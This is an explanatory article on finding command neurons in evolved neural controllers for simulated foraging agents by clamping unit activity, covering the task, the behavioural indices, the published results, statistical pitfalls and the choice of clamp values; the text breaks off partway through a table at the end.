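# Finding command neurons in evolved neural controllers by clamping their activity

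## Evolved controllers, command neurons and clamping

An evolved controller is a neural network that turns a simulated agent's sensor readings into movements. Its connection weights come from many generations of selection, recombination and mutation rather than from gradient training. Some of these networks contain a single artificial neuron, or *unit*, whose activity determines what the whole agent does. For example, holding one such unit active in an agent that forages on a grid makes the agent explore, moving mostly in straight lines and turning at walls. If the unit is held silent instead, the agent grazes, keeping to a small patch of ground and turning aside to inspect whatever lies next to its path. It grazes wherever it is, whether or not there is food nearby.

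Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001) reported this result in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* and called the unit a *command neuron*, after a kind of cell that biologists had described in crayfish. They found it by *clamping*, which means fixing a unit's activity at a chosen value, letting the rest of the network run as usual, and measuring what the agent does. Earlier analyses of evolved networks had typically dealt with three to five units, or with wiring that ran strictly from input to output. The networks in this study had tens of units and more than a hundred connections, and the researchers neither constrained the wiring nor built in a switch.

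### The foraging task

The arena is a walled grid of 30 by 30 cells. Before each life the simulator scatters 250 items of poison over the whole arena and 30 items of food inside a "food zone" in the south-western corner. The zone measures 10 by 10 cells in the original paper, although Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, a review that retells the experiment, gives 10 by 11. The agent starts in a random cell, facing a random direction, and lives for 150 time steps. One such life is an *epoch*, and at its end the agent receives a fitness score:

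$$F = \frac{\text{food eaten} - \text{poison eaten}}{30}$$

An agent that eats all the food and no poison has a fitness of 1. The lowest possible fitness is −2.5, because an agent cannot move during a step in which it eats, so it can eat at most 75 items of poison in 150 steps. An agent that eats 15 items of food and 3 of poison scores 0.4. The best agents without information about their location score close to this. One of them averaged 0.42, which means it ate between 12 and 13 more items of food than poison per life.

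The agent has five probes. Four cover the cell it stands on and the three cells ahead of it (front-left, front and front-right). They distinguish an empty cell, a wall and a cell with something in it, but they give the same reading for food and poison. The fifth, a smell probe, returns +1 if the agent is standing on food, −1 if it is standing on poison, and +1 or −1 at random otherwise. To interpret a smell reading, the network therefore has to combine it with the reading from the probe that detects whether the agent's cell is occupied.

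The agent has four motors. One moves it forward, two turn it 90 degrees left or right, and one makes it eat whatever is in its current cell. The two turning motors cancel out if both are on. The eating motor works only if the agent neither moves nor turns in that step, so every attempt to eat takes up a step, even on an empty cell.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues ran the task with two kinds of agent. *S-type* agents have only the five local probes. *SP-type* agents have two more sensors that give their coordinates in the arena, measured from the south-western corner. Neither type senses which way it is facing, so even an SP-type agent cannot directly sense the direction of the food. The researchers also varied whether the probes could detect the border of the food zone, which gave four versions of the task. How the command neuron works depended heavily on the agent's sensors and little on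 whether the border was detectable.

### Why the task rewards two kinds of behaviour

The food zone covers 100 of the 900 cells, so about eight lives in nine begin outside it. Every item outside the zone is poison, so inspecting one always wastes steps. The zone itself also contains roughly 28 poison items on average, so an item there is about as likely to be food as poison, and inspecting it is often worthwhile.

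An agent that always inspects what its probes detect hardly gets anywhere. Poison occupies roughly 28 per cent of cells, so on nearly half of all steps at least one of the two cells diagonally ahead holds something to turn towards. An agent that always runs straight reaches the zone quickly, but it crosses the zone in about ten steps and picks up only the food in its path. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found that either habit alone gives S-type agents a fitness near zero.

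In the main example, the successful agents of both types had two *behavioural modes*, *exploration* outside the zone and *grazing* inside it. During exploration, they moved in straight lines, ignored items to the side, turned at walls and crossed the zone's border where it was marked. During grazing, they turned towards items on the left and right, turned back at walls and at a marked border, and stayed within a small region. In both modes, agents ate food when they stepped on it. The modes differ in how the agent moves, not in whether it can tell food from poison.

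In *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?*, a chapter of their textbook on evolved neural networks, Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) say that command neurons appeared because agents that kept the two behaviours apart left more offspring. These agents did so because they found the zone faster, avoided more poison and foraged more efficiently than agents that mixed the behaviours.

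Switching at the right moment is a different problem for the two types of agent. An SP-type agent has its coordinates, and the zone is always in the same corner, so a unit that responds to location is enough. An S-type agent lacks this information, but food appears only in the zone, so having just eaten is good evidence of being there. To use that evidence, the network must retain a trace of the meal.

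### Networks of binary units

The controllers can carry such a trace because they are *recurrent*: their connections form loops, so the activity at one step feeds into the next. (In a feed-forward network, signals only travel from input towards output, and nothing remains of an input once it has passed through.)

Apart from the sensory units, which simply hold the sensor readings, every unit is binary. It is either active (1) or silent (0). This is the model neuron of McCulloch and Pitts, and its rule has two parts. The unit adds up the activity of all the units connected to it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, and it becomes active if the sum exceeds a threshold. Writing $x_j(t)$ for the activity of unit $j$ at step $t$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight of the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $\theta_i$ for the threshold of unit $i$:

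$$x_i(t+1) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All units update simultaneously, each using the others' previous activity. In every time step the program reads the sensors, updates the network once, and moves the agent according to the four output units. A direct connection from a sensor to an output can therefore affect movement in the same step, while a signal that passes through another unit arrives one step later.

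A made-up example shows how a loop stores information. Suppose a unit has threshold 0.5 and receives connections of weight +1 from itself, +1 from unit A and −2 from unit B. While all three units are silent, the unit's summed input is 0 and it stays off. If A is active for a single step, the sum is 1 and the unit switches on. When A falls silent, the unit's own activity still contributes 1, so it stays on until B becomes active. That brings the sum to −1 and switches the unit off, and it then stays off. The unit's state depends on which of A and B was active last, possibly many steps ago.

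The controllers in the experiment had between 15 and 50 units, a number that stayed constant within a run. Five of these were sensory units in S-type agents and seven in SP-type agents, and four were outputs. The other 4 to 41 units were *interneurons*, which were not directly connected to a sensor or a motor. Every unit sent a connection to every non-sensory unit, so non-sensory units also connected to themselves. A network with $N$ units, $K$ of them sensory, therefore had $N(N-K)$ weights, which ranged from 150 in the smallest S-type network to 2,250 in the largest.

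### How the weights evolve

The list of weights is the agent's genome. Sensors and motors never change, and the agent does not learn during its life, so any improvement must come from changes in the weights between generations.

A run starts with 100 agents whose weights are random. Each agent lives for one epoch in its own arena and receives a fitness score. The program then carries out 50 matings, each of which yields two offspring. For each mating, it draws two parents at random with probability proportional to fitness and recombines their genomes by point-crossover with probability 0.35. It then mutates the result by picking 2 per cent of the positions and adding a random amount between −0.6 and +0.6 to each, which changes about three weights in the smallest S-type network. The 100 offspring replace the previous generation.

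This cycle ran for 10,000 to 30,000 generations. Average fitness began at about −0.05, slightly worse than doing nothing, and rose until it levelled off. Ten thousand generations, or a million lives, took around four hours of computing. The procedure only keeps more copies of the controllers that scored well, and never calculates how a given weight affects the score, as gradient training would.

An agent's fitness in a single epoch depends heavily on where it starts and where the items lie, so Aharonov-Barki and colleagues averaged the fitness of each agent in the last generation over 5,000 epochs. This brought the standard deviation of the fitness estimate below 0.003, making small effects of clamping measurable.

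They also checked whether the agents performed well enough to be worth analysing. For comparison, they wrote the best program they could for each version of the task, and trained other agents by reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) for up to ten million iterations. Neither the programs nor the trained agents had any memory. The evolved agents came close to the best hand-written programs when they had coordinates, and beat them by a wide margin when they did not. The second result is a first sign, before any analysis of individual units, that the S-type networks hold some record of the past.

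Researchers still build and study such controllers. In *A neuroevolution-driven agent-based model of coral larvae settlement*, Wolpold, Voolstra and von Mammen (2026) evolved networks that steer simulated coral larvae towards places to settle. In *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 experiments on getting one evolved network to perform several logic tasks.

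### Where the term command neuron comes from

The idea that one cell can set off a whole behaviour predates these simulations. Atwood and Wiersma (1967), in *Command Interneurons in the Crayfish Central Nervous System*, recall that Wiersma had produced well-defined movements in crayfish by stimulating single interneurons. The best known of these interneurons are the giant fibres, which trigger the tail flick.

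The term "command neuron" comes from work published in 1964 by Cornelis Wiersma and Kazuo Ikeda on the crayfish's swimmerets, small limbs under the abdomen that beat in a regular rhythm. *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity* (Yoshihara and Ito, 2012) describes how Ikeda first recorded the bursts of nerve activity that accompany the beating. He then dissected the nervous tissue that connects the ganglia and stimulated neurons one by one until he found some that could turn the rhythm on or off, which were the command neurons. Biologists later restricted the term to neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and have since argued about how many cells qualify.

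In an evolved controller, a command neuron is a unit whose activity determines which behaviour the whole agent carries out. It resembles a crayfish command neuron in function only. As Aharonov-Barki and colleagues point out, real command neurons work partly through chemistry, which a binary unit lacks.

### Clamps and lesions

To *clamp* a unit is to hold its activity at a chosen value $c$ while the rest of the network runs normally. In the equation above, the program sets $x_i = c$ at every step instead of computing the sum for unit $i$. The activity of the other units may still change a great deal through the loops. The clamped unit's contribution to unit $k$ is now the constant $w_{ki}c$, which still affects unit $k$ but no longer carries any information about what is happening to the agent.

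To *lesion* a unit or connection is to remove its influence, usually by silencing the unit or cutting the connection. A silent unit in these networks has activity 0, so it sends 0 through every connection, whatever the weight. Clamping a unit silent therefore has exactly the same effect on the other units as cutting all its outgoing connections. This would not be true if the silent state were −1, as in some other binary networks, because a silenced unit would still send a signal. Clamping a unit active is unlike any lesion and closer to what Ikeda did with his electrode, except that the experimenter can keep the unit on for as long as they like.

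Both operations are hard to carry out cleanly in an animal. Yoshihara and Ito describe how methods for the fruit fly took a long time to develop. Early genetic methods could silence a chosen group of neurons, but only for long periods, during which the nervous system may compensate for the loss and make any change in behaviour hard to interpret. A later method used a mutant protein that blocks transmission soon after the fly is warmed to about 30°C. The protein also has other functions in the cell, so the block can have side effects. Switching on chosen neurons in a freely moving fly became possible only with ion channels that researchers could open on demand. In the first demonstration, a flash of light released a chemical that had been injected into the fly, and the fly jumped and beat its wings.

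In a simulated agent, clamping a unit means overwriting one number. The experimenter can clamp any unit, at any value and from any time step, then undo the clamp and run the same agent again. Any other change in the network is a consequence of the clamp, and the agent does not tire or heal. Ruppin adds that the researcher controls the environment completely and has a full record of both the network and the behaviour. But he considers it very difficult to work out how the network processes information, even for a small agent whose every weight is known.

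## Measuring the behaviour and clamping each unit in turn

The search for a command neuron starts with the agent's behaviour, because nobody can show that a unit switches between two modes without a way to measure which mode the agent is in. The procedure has six steps:

1. Watch the unclamped agent in many arenas and name the behavioural modes it seems to have.
2. Define numerical indices that should differ between the modes, and write down which way each one should move.
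3. Measure the indices in the unclamped agent to get a baseline.
4. Clamp one unit active from the start of every epoch and measure the indices again over many epochs.
5. Clamp the same unit silent and repeat the measurement, then release it and go on to the next unit.
6. Look for a unit that moves all the indices towards one mode when clamped active and towards the other mode when clamped silent.

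Aharonov-Barki and colleagues report that they watched the agents, distinguished exploration from grazing, defined five indices and then clamped units systematically, in roughly that order. In successful agents from all four versions of the task, they found a unit that met the condition in step 6, although some agents that evolved with the food zone in the middle of the arena had no single switch.

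### Why fitness is not enough

Fitness is the obvious thing to measure, since the program calculates it anyway. If it falls when the experimenter clamps a unit, the unit evidently matters to the agent. But the fall gives no indication of what the unit does. Suppose an agent normally scores 0.4, and a clamp brings its score down to about 0. Any of the following could have happened (the numbers are made up):

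- The agent always explores. It runs through the food zone, eats one item of food and no poison, and scores 1/30, or 0.03.
- The agent always grazes. It starts far from the zone, spends its life inspecting poison without eating any, and scores 0.
- The agent finds the zone and changes modes normally, but its eating motor never switches on. It scores 0.
- The agent can no longer tell food from poison. It eats eight items of each and scores 0.

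An agent stuck in exploration or grazing still has one normal mode intact, while an agent that cannot eat, or that eats poison as readily as food, has lost something both modes need. The experimenter wants to tell these cases apart, but the four scores are practically the same.

Fitness can collapse even when the network is intact. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues moved the food zone to the northern wall, their SP-type agents scored close to zero because they kept exploring and grazing in the same places.

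Screening units by their effect on fitness is a quick way to find candidate command neurons. In one S-type agent, holding each interneuron in turn at its average activity significantly reduced fitness only for the command neuron. But clamping a unit that the agent needed for eating could also have reduced fitness, so the experimenter still has to look at the behaviour.

### The five indices

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues used these measures:

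1. **Time to reach the food zone.** The number of steps before the agent first enters the zone in an epoch. This should be short in exploration and long in grazing.
2. **Return time.** The number of steps the agent takes to get back to the zone after leaving it. This should be long in exploration and short in grazing.
3. **Turns towards items.** Out of all steps with an item on the left or right of the agent's sensory field, the percentage in which it turns to inspect the item. This should be low in exploration and high in grazing.
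4. **Turns overall.** The percentage of all steps in which the agent turns. This should also be low in exploration and high in grazing.
5. **Arena coverage.** A measure of how densely the agent covers the area it moves through, which should be low in exploration and high in grazing.

Coverage is the only one that takes some calculation. It is the share of the arena's cells that the agent visits, divided by the share of the arena taken up by the smallest rectangle containing all those cells. If the agent visits $n$ different cells and the rectangle has $A$ cells, then in an arena of 900 cells:

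$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n/900}{A/900} = \frac{n}{A}$$

Suppose an exploring agent walks along 20 cells of a row, then turns and walks up a column until its path spans 15 rows. The corner cell belongs to both the row and the column, so the agent has visited 20 + 15 − 1 = 34 cells, or 3.8 per cent of the arena. The rectangle around the path measures 20 by 15, which is 300 cells or 33.3 per cent of the arena, so coverage is 3.8/33.3, or 0.11. A grazing agent might visit almost as many cells, 30, inside a patch of 8 by 7, which gives a coverage of 30/56, or 0.54.

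The index fails in extreme cases. An agent that runs along a single row all its life visits every cell of a rectangle one cell wide, so its coverage is 1, the highest possible value for grazing. In practice, the exploring agents turn at walls, which extends the rectangle in both dimensions and lowers the coverage.

Using both time indices helps the experimenter distinguish an agent that has changed its mode from one that is merely slow. A change of mode should move the two times in opposite directions, whereas a clamp that only made the agent slow or clumsy would increase both.

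The other three indices overlap a good deal, because turns towards items are also turns, and an agent that turns a lot tends to stay in a small area. Agreement among all five indices is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measurements would be.

Some kinds of damage can also imitate a mode. If a clamp makes the agent spin on the spot, an agent that starts outside the food zone will never reach it. It turns in every step, often towards an item, and its coverage is 1 because it visits the only cell in a one-cell rectangle. Four indices have moved in the direction of grazing, and the return time has no value because the agent never leaves the zone. An experimenter who checked only the directions of change might label this unit a switch. To avoid this mistake, they can watch the clamped agent, compare the size of each index with normal grazing, and check that the agent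 can still do what both modes require. On this last point, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues report that agents could still tell food from poison whatever the researchers did to the interneurons.

### What the two clamps did

The published table covers one successful agent of each type. Each value is an average over 2,000 epochs, followed by its standard error, which indicates how much such an average typically varies by chance.

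| Agent and index | Unclamped | Clamped active | Clamped silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-type, time to reach zone (steps) | 55.7 ± 0.85 | 53.5 ± 0.84 | 113.8 ± 1.32 |
| S-type, return time (steps) | 24.2 ± 0.56 | 93.7 ± 0.39 | 15.2 ± 0.3 |
| S-type, turns towards items (%) | 22.5 ± 0.11 | 17.1 ± 0.08 | 30.1 ± 0.18 |
| S-type, turns overall (%) | 17.3 ± 0.06 | 16.1 ± 0.06 | 20.7 ± 0.12 |
| S-type, arena coverage | 0.22 ± 0.003 | 0.16 ± 0.0002 | 0.53 ± 0.005 |
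| SP-type, time to reach zone (steps) | 45.4 ± 0.68 | 44 ± 0.66 | 105.2 ± 1.37 |
| SP-type, return time (steps) | 13.5 ± 0.38 | 53.5 ± 0.36 | 12.5 ± 0.3 |
| SP-type, turns towards items (%) | 23 ± 0.19 | 4.9 ± 0.05 | 37.7 ± 0.3 |
| SP-type, turns overall (%) | 16.3 ± 0.14 | 5.7 ± 0.03 | 25.6 ± 0.28 |
| SP-type, arena coverage | 0.30 ± 0.005 | 0.21 ± 0.002 | 0.63 ± 0.009 |

(The error of 0.0002 for the S-type agent's coverage is probably a misprint. It would mean that coverage hardly varied between lives that began in random places.)

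In both agents, all five indices differ in the expected direction between the active and the silent clamp. Each index's unclamped value lies between its two clamped values, as it should if the normal agent spends part of its life in each mode.

The time indices give the clearest evidence against general damage. When its command neuron is clamped active, the S-type agent reaches the zone about as quickly as usual but takes almost four times as long to come back after leaving (93.7 steps instead of 24.2). With the same unit clamped silent, it takes twice as long to reach the zone but comes back sooner than usual, after 15.2 steps. Each clamp therefore worsens one measure without harming the other. The SP-type agent follows the same pattern. Without clamping, both agents do well on both measures, because they explore until they find the zone and are often still grazing when they stray out of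 it.

The S-type agent reached the zone 2.2 steps sooner when clamped active than when unclamped. This is less than two standard errors of the difference, so it could be chance. If the difference is real, the reason may be that the program resets the network to silence at the start of each epoch. The S-type command neuron then stays silent for a few steps, so an unclamped agent grazes briefly before exploring, while an agent clamped active explores from the start.

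The effects differ greatly in size between the agents. In the SP-type agent, the active clamp reduces turns towards items from 23 to 4.9 per cent, and the silent clamp raises them to 37.7 per cent. Overall turning falls from 16.3 to 5.7 per cent with the active clamp and rises to 25.6 per cent with the silent one. In a life of 150 steps, the agent turns about 24 times without a clamp, 9 times with the active clamp and 38 times with the silent one.

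The S-type agent's turning changes much less. Clamping its command neuron active lowers overall turning from 17.3 to 16.1 per cent, a drop of fewer than two turns per life. The standard errors are small enough to rule out chance, but someone watching the agent would probably not notice the difference. Turns towards items fall only from 22.5 to 17.1 per cent.

This agent also does not completely ignore items to the side while exploring. With food or poison in about 31 per cent of cells, an agent that turned on 16.1 per cent of steps regardless of what lay beside it would turn towards an item on about 9.5 per cent of the steps that count for this index. The actual figure is nearly twice that. "Exploration" accurately describes the SP-type agent's behaviour, but in this S-type agent it describes only a tendency to keep going. Its return time and coverage show the change of mode much better than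 its turning does.

If the unclamped agent alternates between the modes that the clamps produce, its turning indices should be weighted averages of the clamped values, and both indices should give about the same weighting. For the SP-type agent, turns towards items give a grazing share of (23 − 4.9)/(37.7 − 4.9), or 55 per cent, and turns overall give 53 per cent. For the S-type agent, the shares are 42 and 26 per cent. Some disagreement is expected because the food zone holds more items than other areas of the same size, which gives grazing extra weight in the index for turns towards items. The clamped agents also spend their time in different parts of the arena from the unclamped ones. Even so, two fixed modes describe the SP-type agent better than the S-type agent.

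### The 150-step limit

A life ends after 150 steps whether or not the agent has reached the zone. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues do not state how they calculated the time indices for a life in which the agent never reached the zone, or left it and never returned. An experimenter could count such a life as 150 steps, count the steps that remained, or leave it out, and these choices can produce quite different averages.

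If they counted 150 steps for an agent that never arrived, the highest average to expect would be about 133 steps (150 × 8/9), because about one life in nine begins inside the zone and scores 0. The S-type agent averaged 113.8 steps under the silent clamp, not far below this limit. Longer lives would probably have raised the average and widened the gap between the modes. If they left out unsuccessful lives, the average would come only from agents that happened to start close enough, and would underestimate the effect even more.

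Return times have a lower maximum because the agent must first reach the zone and leave it. An agent that leaves at step 60 has only 90 steps left to return. The S-type agent's 93.7 steps under the active clamp therefore probably reflect many lives in which it never came back, and the exact number may depend on the scoring rule. The clamp clearly lengthens return times, but "almost four times as long" is only a rough estimate.

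A safer option is to report both the percentage of lives in which the agent arrived or returned at all and the average time in those lives. Extending the epoch during testing would also help, but the agent would then eat more of the food than it did in any life during evolution, which could change its behaviour.

### How many epochs each measurement needs

Multiplying a standard error in the table, calculated over 2,000 epochs, by $\sqrt{2000}$ (44.7) gives the standard deviation between single epochs. The unclamped S-type agent takes an average of 55.7 steps to reach the zone, with a standard error of 0.85, so the standard deviation is 0.85 × 44.7, or 38 steps.

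The number of epochs needed depends on this variation and on the size of the effect. If single epochs have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the two conditions, and the true difference is $d$, then the number of epochs per condition that makes the difference equal to $k$ standard errors is:

$$n = \frac{k^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{d^2}$$

Taking $k = 4$, a fairly strict standard, gives very different requirements for three effects in the S-type agent:

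| Comparison with the unclamped agent | Difference | Epochs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach zone, clamped silent | 58.1 steps | 24 |
| Turns overall, clamped active | 1.2 percentage points | 160 |
| Time to reach zone, clamped active | 2.2 steps | about 9,400 |

A few dozen epochs would have been enough to detect the largest effects of the clamp. The study's 2,000 epochs were more than enough to detect the weak effect on turning, but too few to determine whether the active clamp makes the agent reach the zone sooner. An experimenter can save time by screening all units with about 200 epochs per condition and then measuring the promising ones more precisely.

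Using the same arenas, starting positions and random smell readings for every clamp also helps, because each epoch then has a matching unclamped epoch and some of the variation between arenas cancels out. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) removed behavioural variability altogether by feeding the network precomputed inputs while silencing each neuron's recurrent output in turn. Precomputed inputs would not work for the foraging indices, which measure the agent's movements, because those movements determine what it senses next.

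### How many clamps a full screen takes

Two clamps for each interneuron plus the unclamped baseline make 9 conditions for the smallest network (4 interneurons) and 83 for the largest (41 interneurons). At 2,000 epochs per condition, testing the largest network takes 166,000 simulated lives, or around 40 minutes if the simulations ran at the speed of the evolutionary runs.

The four output units are also worth screening, because their recurrent connections could in principle help maintain a mode. Including them adds eight conditions. Their results are harder to interpret because clamping an output also fixes a motor command. For example, an agent whose forward motor is always on will travel a long way, whatever mode the rest of the network is in. Clamping a sensory unit in effect gives the agent a false sensor reading, which can help show what triggers a mode but does not locate the switch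 inside the network.

With 41 interneurons, two clamps and five indices, the screen involves 410 comparisons with the baseline. Even if no unit had any effect, about 19 of them would differ by more than two standard errors by chance. At four standard errors, the expected number is well below one, which is the reason for the strict standard above.

With enough epochs, however, even a trivial effect passes any statistical test, as the S-type agent's two missing turns illustrate. The experimenter therefore needs to decide how large an effect must be to count as a change of behaviour. One reasonable requirement is that the clamped agent behaves roughly as the unclamped agent does in the corresponding mode. To check this, the experimenter can calculate the turning indices separately for the unclamped agent's steps inside and outside the food zone.

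### Choosing the indices before clamping

The choice of indices can also produce a false result. An agent's path can yield dozens of measurements, such as average speed, distance from walls, number of left turns and time spent standing still. Suppose an experimenter clamps a unit, sees that the agent now keeps to the left-hand wall, and then defines a "wall-following mode" by distance from that wall. The unit will pass the test because the experimenter built the test from the effect. Nearly any unit with a strong connection to a motor could be classed as a command neuron this way.

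*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in research on AI systems generally. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social images in a dead salmon. Several methods for explaining neural networks, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper proposes testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses and quantifying the uncertainty.

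The first generation of every evolutionary run consists of networks with random weights, which provide an easy comparison. An experimenter could run the same clamping test on a few hundred of these networks and count how many units appear to switch the agent between exploration and grazing. If many do, the criteria for identifying command neurons are too loose.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues can reasonably argue that they did not fit the indices to the result, because the indices follow from a description of the unclamped agents and the same five work in two agents that evolved separately with different sensors. But they do not report whether they fixed the definitions before they began clamping. They also give the indices only for the command neurons, so a reader cannot see how close the next-best unit came. A table of the indices for every unit would show this, and would be short for controllers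 of this size.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) used some of these safeguards in a simulated fly whose neural network is based on a map of the fly's own wiring. The researchers artificially drove selected neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord. They used change in heading as the score for neurons that turn the animal, and change in speed as the score for two other targets. They also drove two kinds of neuron unrelated to walking, scored those on both measures, and ran the simulation with no neuron driven as a baseline. They ran each condition in the intact network 20 times. For the foraging tests, they wrote down in advance how they would replace runs that ended in a physics simulation fault, and they counted the runs they excluded.

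These researchers chose neurons whose role they could partly predict. Someone screening an evolved controller has no such predictions to start from, so it makes sense to explore possible indices on one set of epochs, or one agent, and test them on another.

### Earlier analyses of evolved robots

Researchers had looked for the causes of behaviour in evolved controllers before the foraging study. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues mention that Gallagher and Beer lesioned selected neurons in a 22-neuron controller for visually guided walking. According to Ruppin, the designers of a vision-guided robot systematically clamped neuronal activity and observed how the robot moved.

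The robot comes from Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*. It hung from a motorised frame that moved it around a walled area, and a camera supplied its view. The controller received the average brightness of a few circular patches of the image, and the size and position of these patches evolved along with the network. The best controller for approaching a small white target could also follow a moving one. It used two of the patches, and Harvey and colleagues worked out how the robot would move at different levels of brightness:

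| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Turns on the spot |
| Low | Medium high | Moves in a circle of medium radius |
| Low | Very high | Turns on the spot |
| High | Any level | Moves in a straight line |

The robot therefore rotates until the target appears in patch 1 and then drives towards it. If it loses the target, it rotates again. Its circling at medium brightness makes its pursuit of a moving target surprisingly smooth.

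This analysis is narrower than the procedure Ruppin describes. It relates the robot's movement to its visual inputs, and the paper does not report clamping the internal units one at a time. Bright light in patch 1 puts the robot into a distinct mode, so an external stimulus can trigger that mode. The analysis does not show whether a single unit inside the network could produce the same movement regardless of what the camera sees, as the command neuron does in the foraging agents.

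The robot also shows why an experimenter should not rely on the labels of units. A software error had switched off the touch sensors, and one of the units meant to receive their signals produced random noise instead. In the evolved controller, this noise feeds the loops that make the robot turn on the spot, so a screen that left out the unit as "only an input" would have missed part of the mechanism.

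A still earlier study, *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992), found an internal switch without clamping any units. The researchers evolved simulated robots with two light sensors to go to the centre of a circular arena and stay there. The best robot approached the centre and then spun on the spot. To explain this behaviour, the researchers removed unused units from the wiring diagram, turned off the network's internal noise and compared the activity of the remaining units with the robot's movement. They found that one unit, originally an input for a touch sensor, controlled the change from approaching to spinning. Bright light kept this unit active during the approach, and its activity suppressed the units that cause spinning. At the centre the light was dimmer, so the unit fell silent and the robot began to spin.

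The activity records and the wiring both support this account, and clamping would test it directly. If the unit is the switch, holding it active should stop the robot from spinning even at the centre, and holding it silent should make the robot spin wherever it is.

Cliff and colleagues also analysed the second-best robot, which came from a separate population. It also went to the centre and stayed there, but it drove backwards and ended in tight circles instead of a spin. Its network was very different. It used only one of its two light sensors, and its turns depended on another unit with different connections. Two controllers can thus behave nearly the same way but work differently, so an experimenter who has found the switch in one still has to screen the other from the beginning.

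## Choosing the value a unit is held at

The clamps described so far hold a unit at 1 or at 0. An experimenter can also hold it at its average activity, feed it values from other moments, or cut its connections. Each intervention tests something different, so a unit can look vital under one and irrelevant under another even when both experiments are done correctly.

| Intervention | What it removes | What it keeps | What it means if behaviour does not change |
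|---|---|---|---|
| Hold silent (0) | The unit's whole signal | Nothing | The agent can do without the unit's activity, or the unit was nearly always silent anyway |
| Hold fully active | The unit's variation | The strongest signal it can send | Switching the unit on is not enough to change the behaviour, or it was nearly always on anyway |
| Mean clamp | The unit's variation | Its average influence | The agent does not need the variation, but may still need the level |
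| Resample from other situations | The match between the unit's value and the current situation | The unit's normal range of values | Nothing that differs between the sampled situations has to pass through this unit |
| Copy from one chosen situation | The unit's normal response to the current situation | A natural value that belongs to the chosen situation | This unit alone does not carry the difference between the two situations |
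| Cut the inputs | Everything the unit receives | Its resting output, which may be on or off | The agent does not need the unit to respond to anything |
| Cut the outputs | The unit's influence on the rest of the network | Its own activity, which the experimenter can still record | The same as for holding it silent |

In every row, another unit may also be doing the same job, which no clamp on a single unit can rule out.

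Ruppin lists knocking out a unit, severing its incoming connections and severing its outgoing ones as different ways to make a lesion. The effect of cutting the inputs is the easiest to misread. In the binary controllers, a unit without inputs has a sum of 0, so it is silent if its threshold is zero or positive and permanently active if its threshold is negative. The effect also depends on whether the unit's connection to itself is cut. The made-up memory unit described earlier had a threshold of 0.5 and a connection of +1 to itself. If the experimenter cuts its other inputs but leaves this connection, the unit stays permanently in the state it was in when they were cut.

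When an agent acts over many steps, the experimenter can resample a unit's activity by drawing a new value at random for every step or by replaying the unit's complete record from another life. Random draws would make a command neuron switch on and off erratically, whereas a replay preserves how long it stays on or off. If the agent copes with the replay but not with the random draws, it needs the neuron to stay on or off for its usual lengths of time, but not to switch at the right moments.

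### Why binary units make the choice easy

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), puts all clamp values on one scale. Suppose a unit has activity $a$ in the current situation and $a'$ in a contrasting one. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the difference $\Delta = a' - a$, a clamp value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 holds the unit at its normal value, −1 holds it at its value in the contrasting situation, and 0 holds it halfway between the two.

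An idealised command neuron is always 1 during exploration and 0 during grazing. For an exploring agent, $m$ is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is −1, so the active clamp has a dose of +1 and the silent clamp a dose of −1. Both clamps therefore hold the unit at a value it also takes when unclamped.

Suppose the unit is graded, so it can take any value in a range, and its activity is 3 during exploration and 2 during grazing. Silencing it gives a dose of 2 × 2.5/(−1), or −5, in an exploring agent and +5 in a grazing agent. Silencing is meant to remove the unit's signal, but here it makes the signal five times stronger, because 0 is five times as far from the midpoint of 2.5 as the normal grazing value is.

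A mean clamp is gentler but not always neutral. If this agent explores for 80 per cent of its life, the unit's average is 2.8. The dose is then +0.6 when the agent is exploring and −0.6 when it is grazing, so the clamp biases the agent towards exploration in both cases.

The effects of a small dose cannot be predicted by scaling down those of a large one. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues varied the activity of the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict and measured how the contributions of later parts of the network changed. Between −1 and +1, most of these contributions changed nearly in proportion to the dose, but below −1 the response levelled off.

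Even with binary units, holding each unit at a natural value does not guarantee a natural state for the network. If two units are normally always active together, silencing one puts the network in a state it never visited during evolution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states of two graded units fill a disc of radius $r$, combining one unit's value from one state with the other's from a second state can produce a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Copying values is always safe only if the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, so that each unit's range does not depend on the other unit's value.

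Such departures are harmless if they don't affect the rest of the network. They are more serious if they activate pathways that normal activity doesn't use, because those pathways can produce exactly the behaviour the experimenter predicted, as Grant and colleagues show with constructed examples. In the foraging agents, the best safeguard is to compare the clamped behaviour with normal exploration and grazing.

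### A unit that only supplies a constant

Suppose a graded unit has a steady activity of about 2.5, varying only between 2.4 and 2.6. It sends its activity $a$ through a connection of weight 0.8 to a unit that makes the agent turn. The turning unit also receives a signal $s$, which is +0.5 if there is an item to the side and −0.5 if there is not, and it becomes active when

$$0.8a + s > 2$$

Different clamps on the steady unit give these results:

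| Activity of the steady unit | Sum with an item | Sum without an item | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
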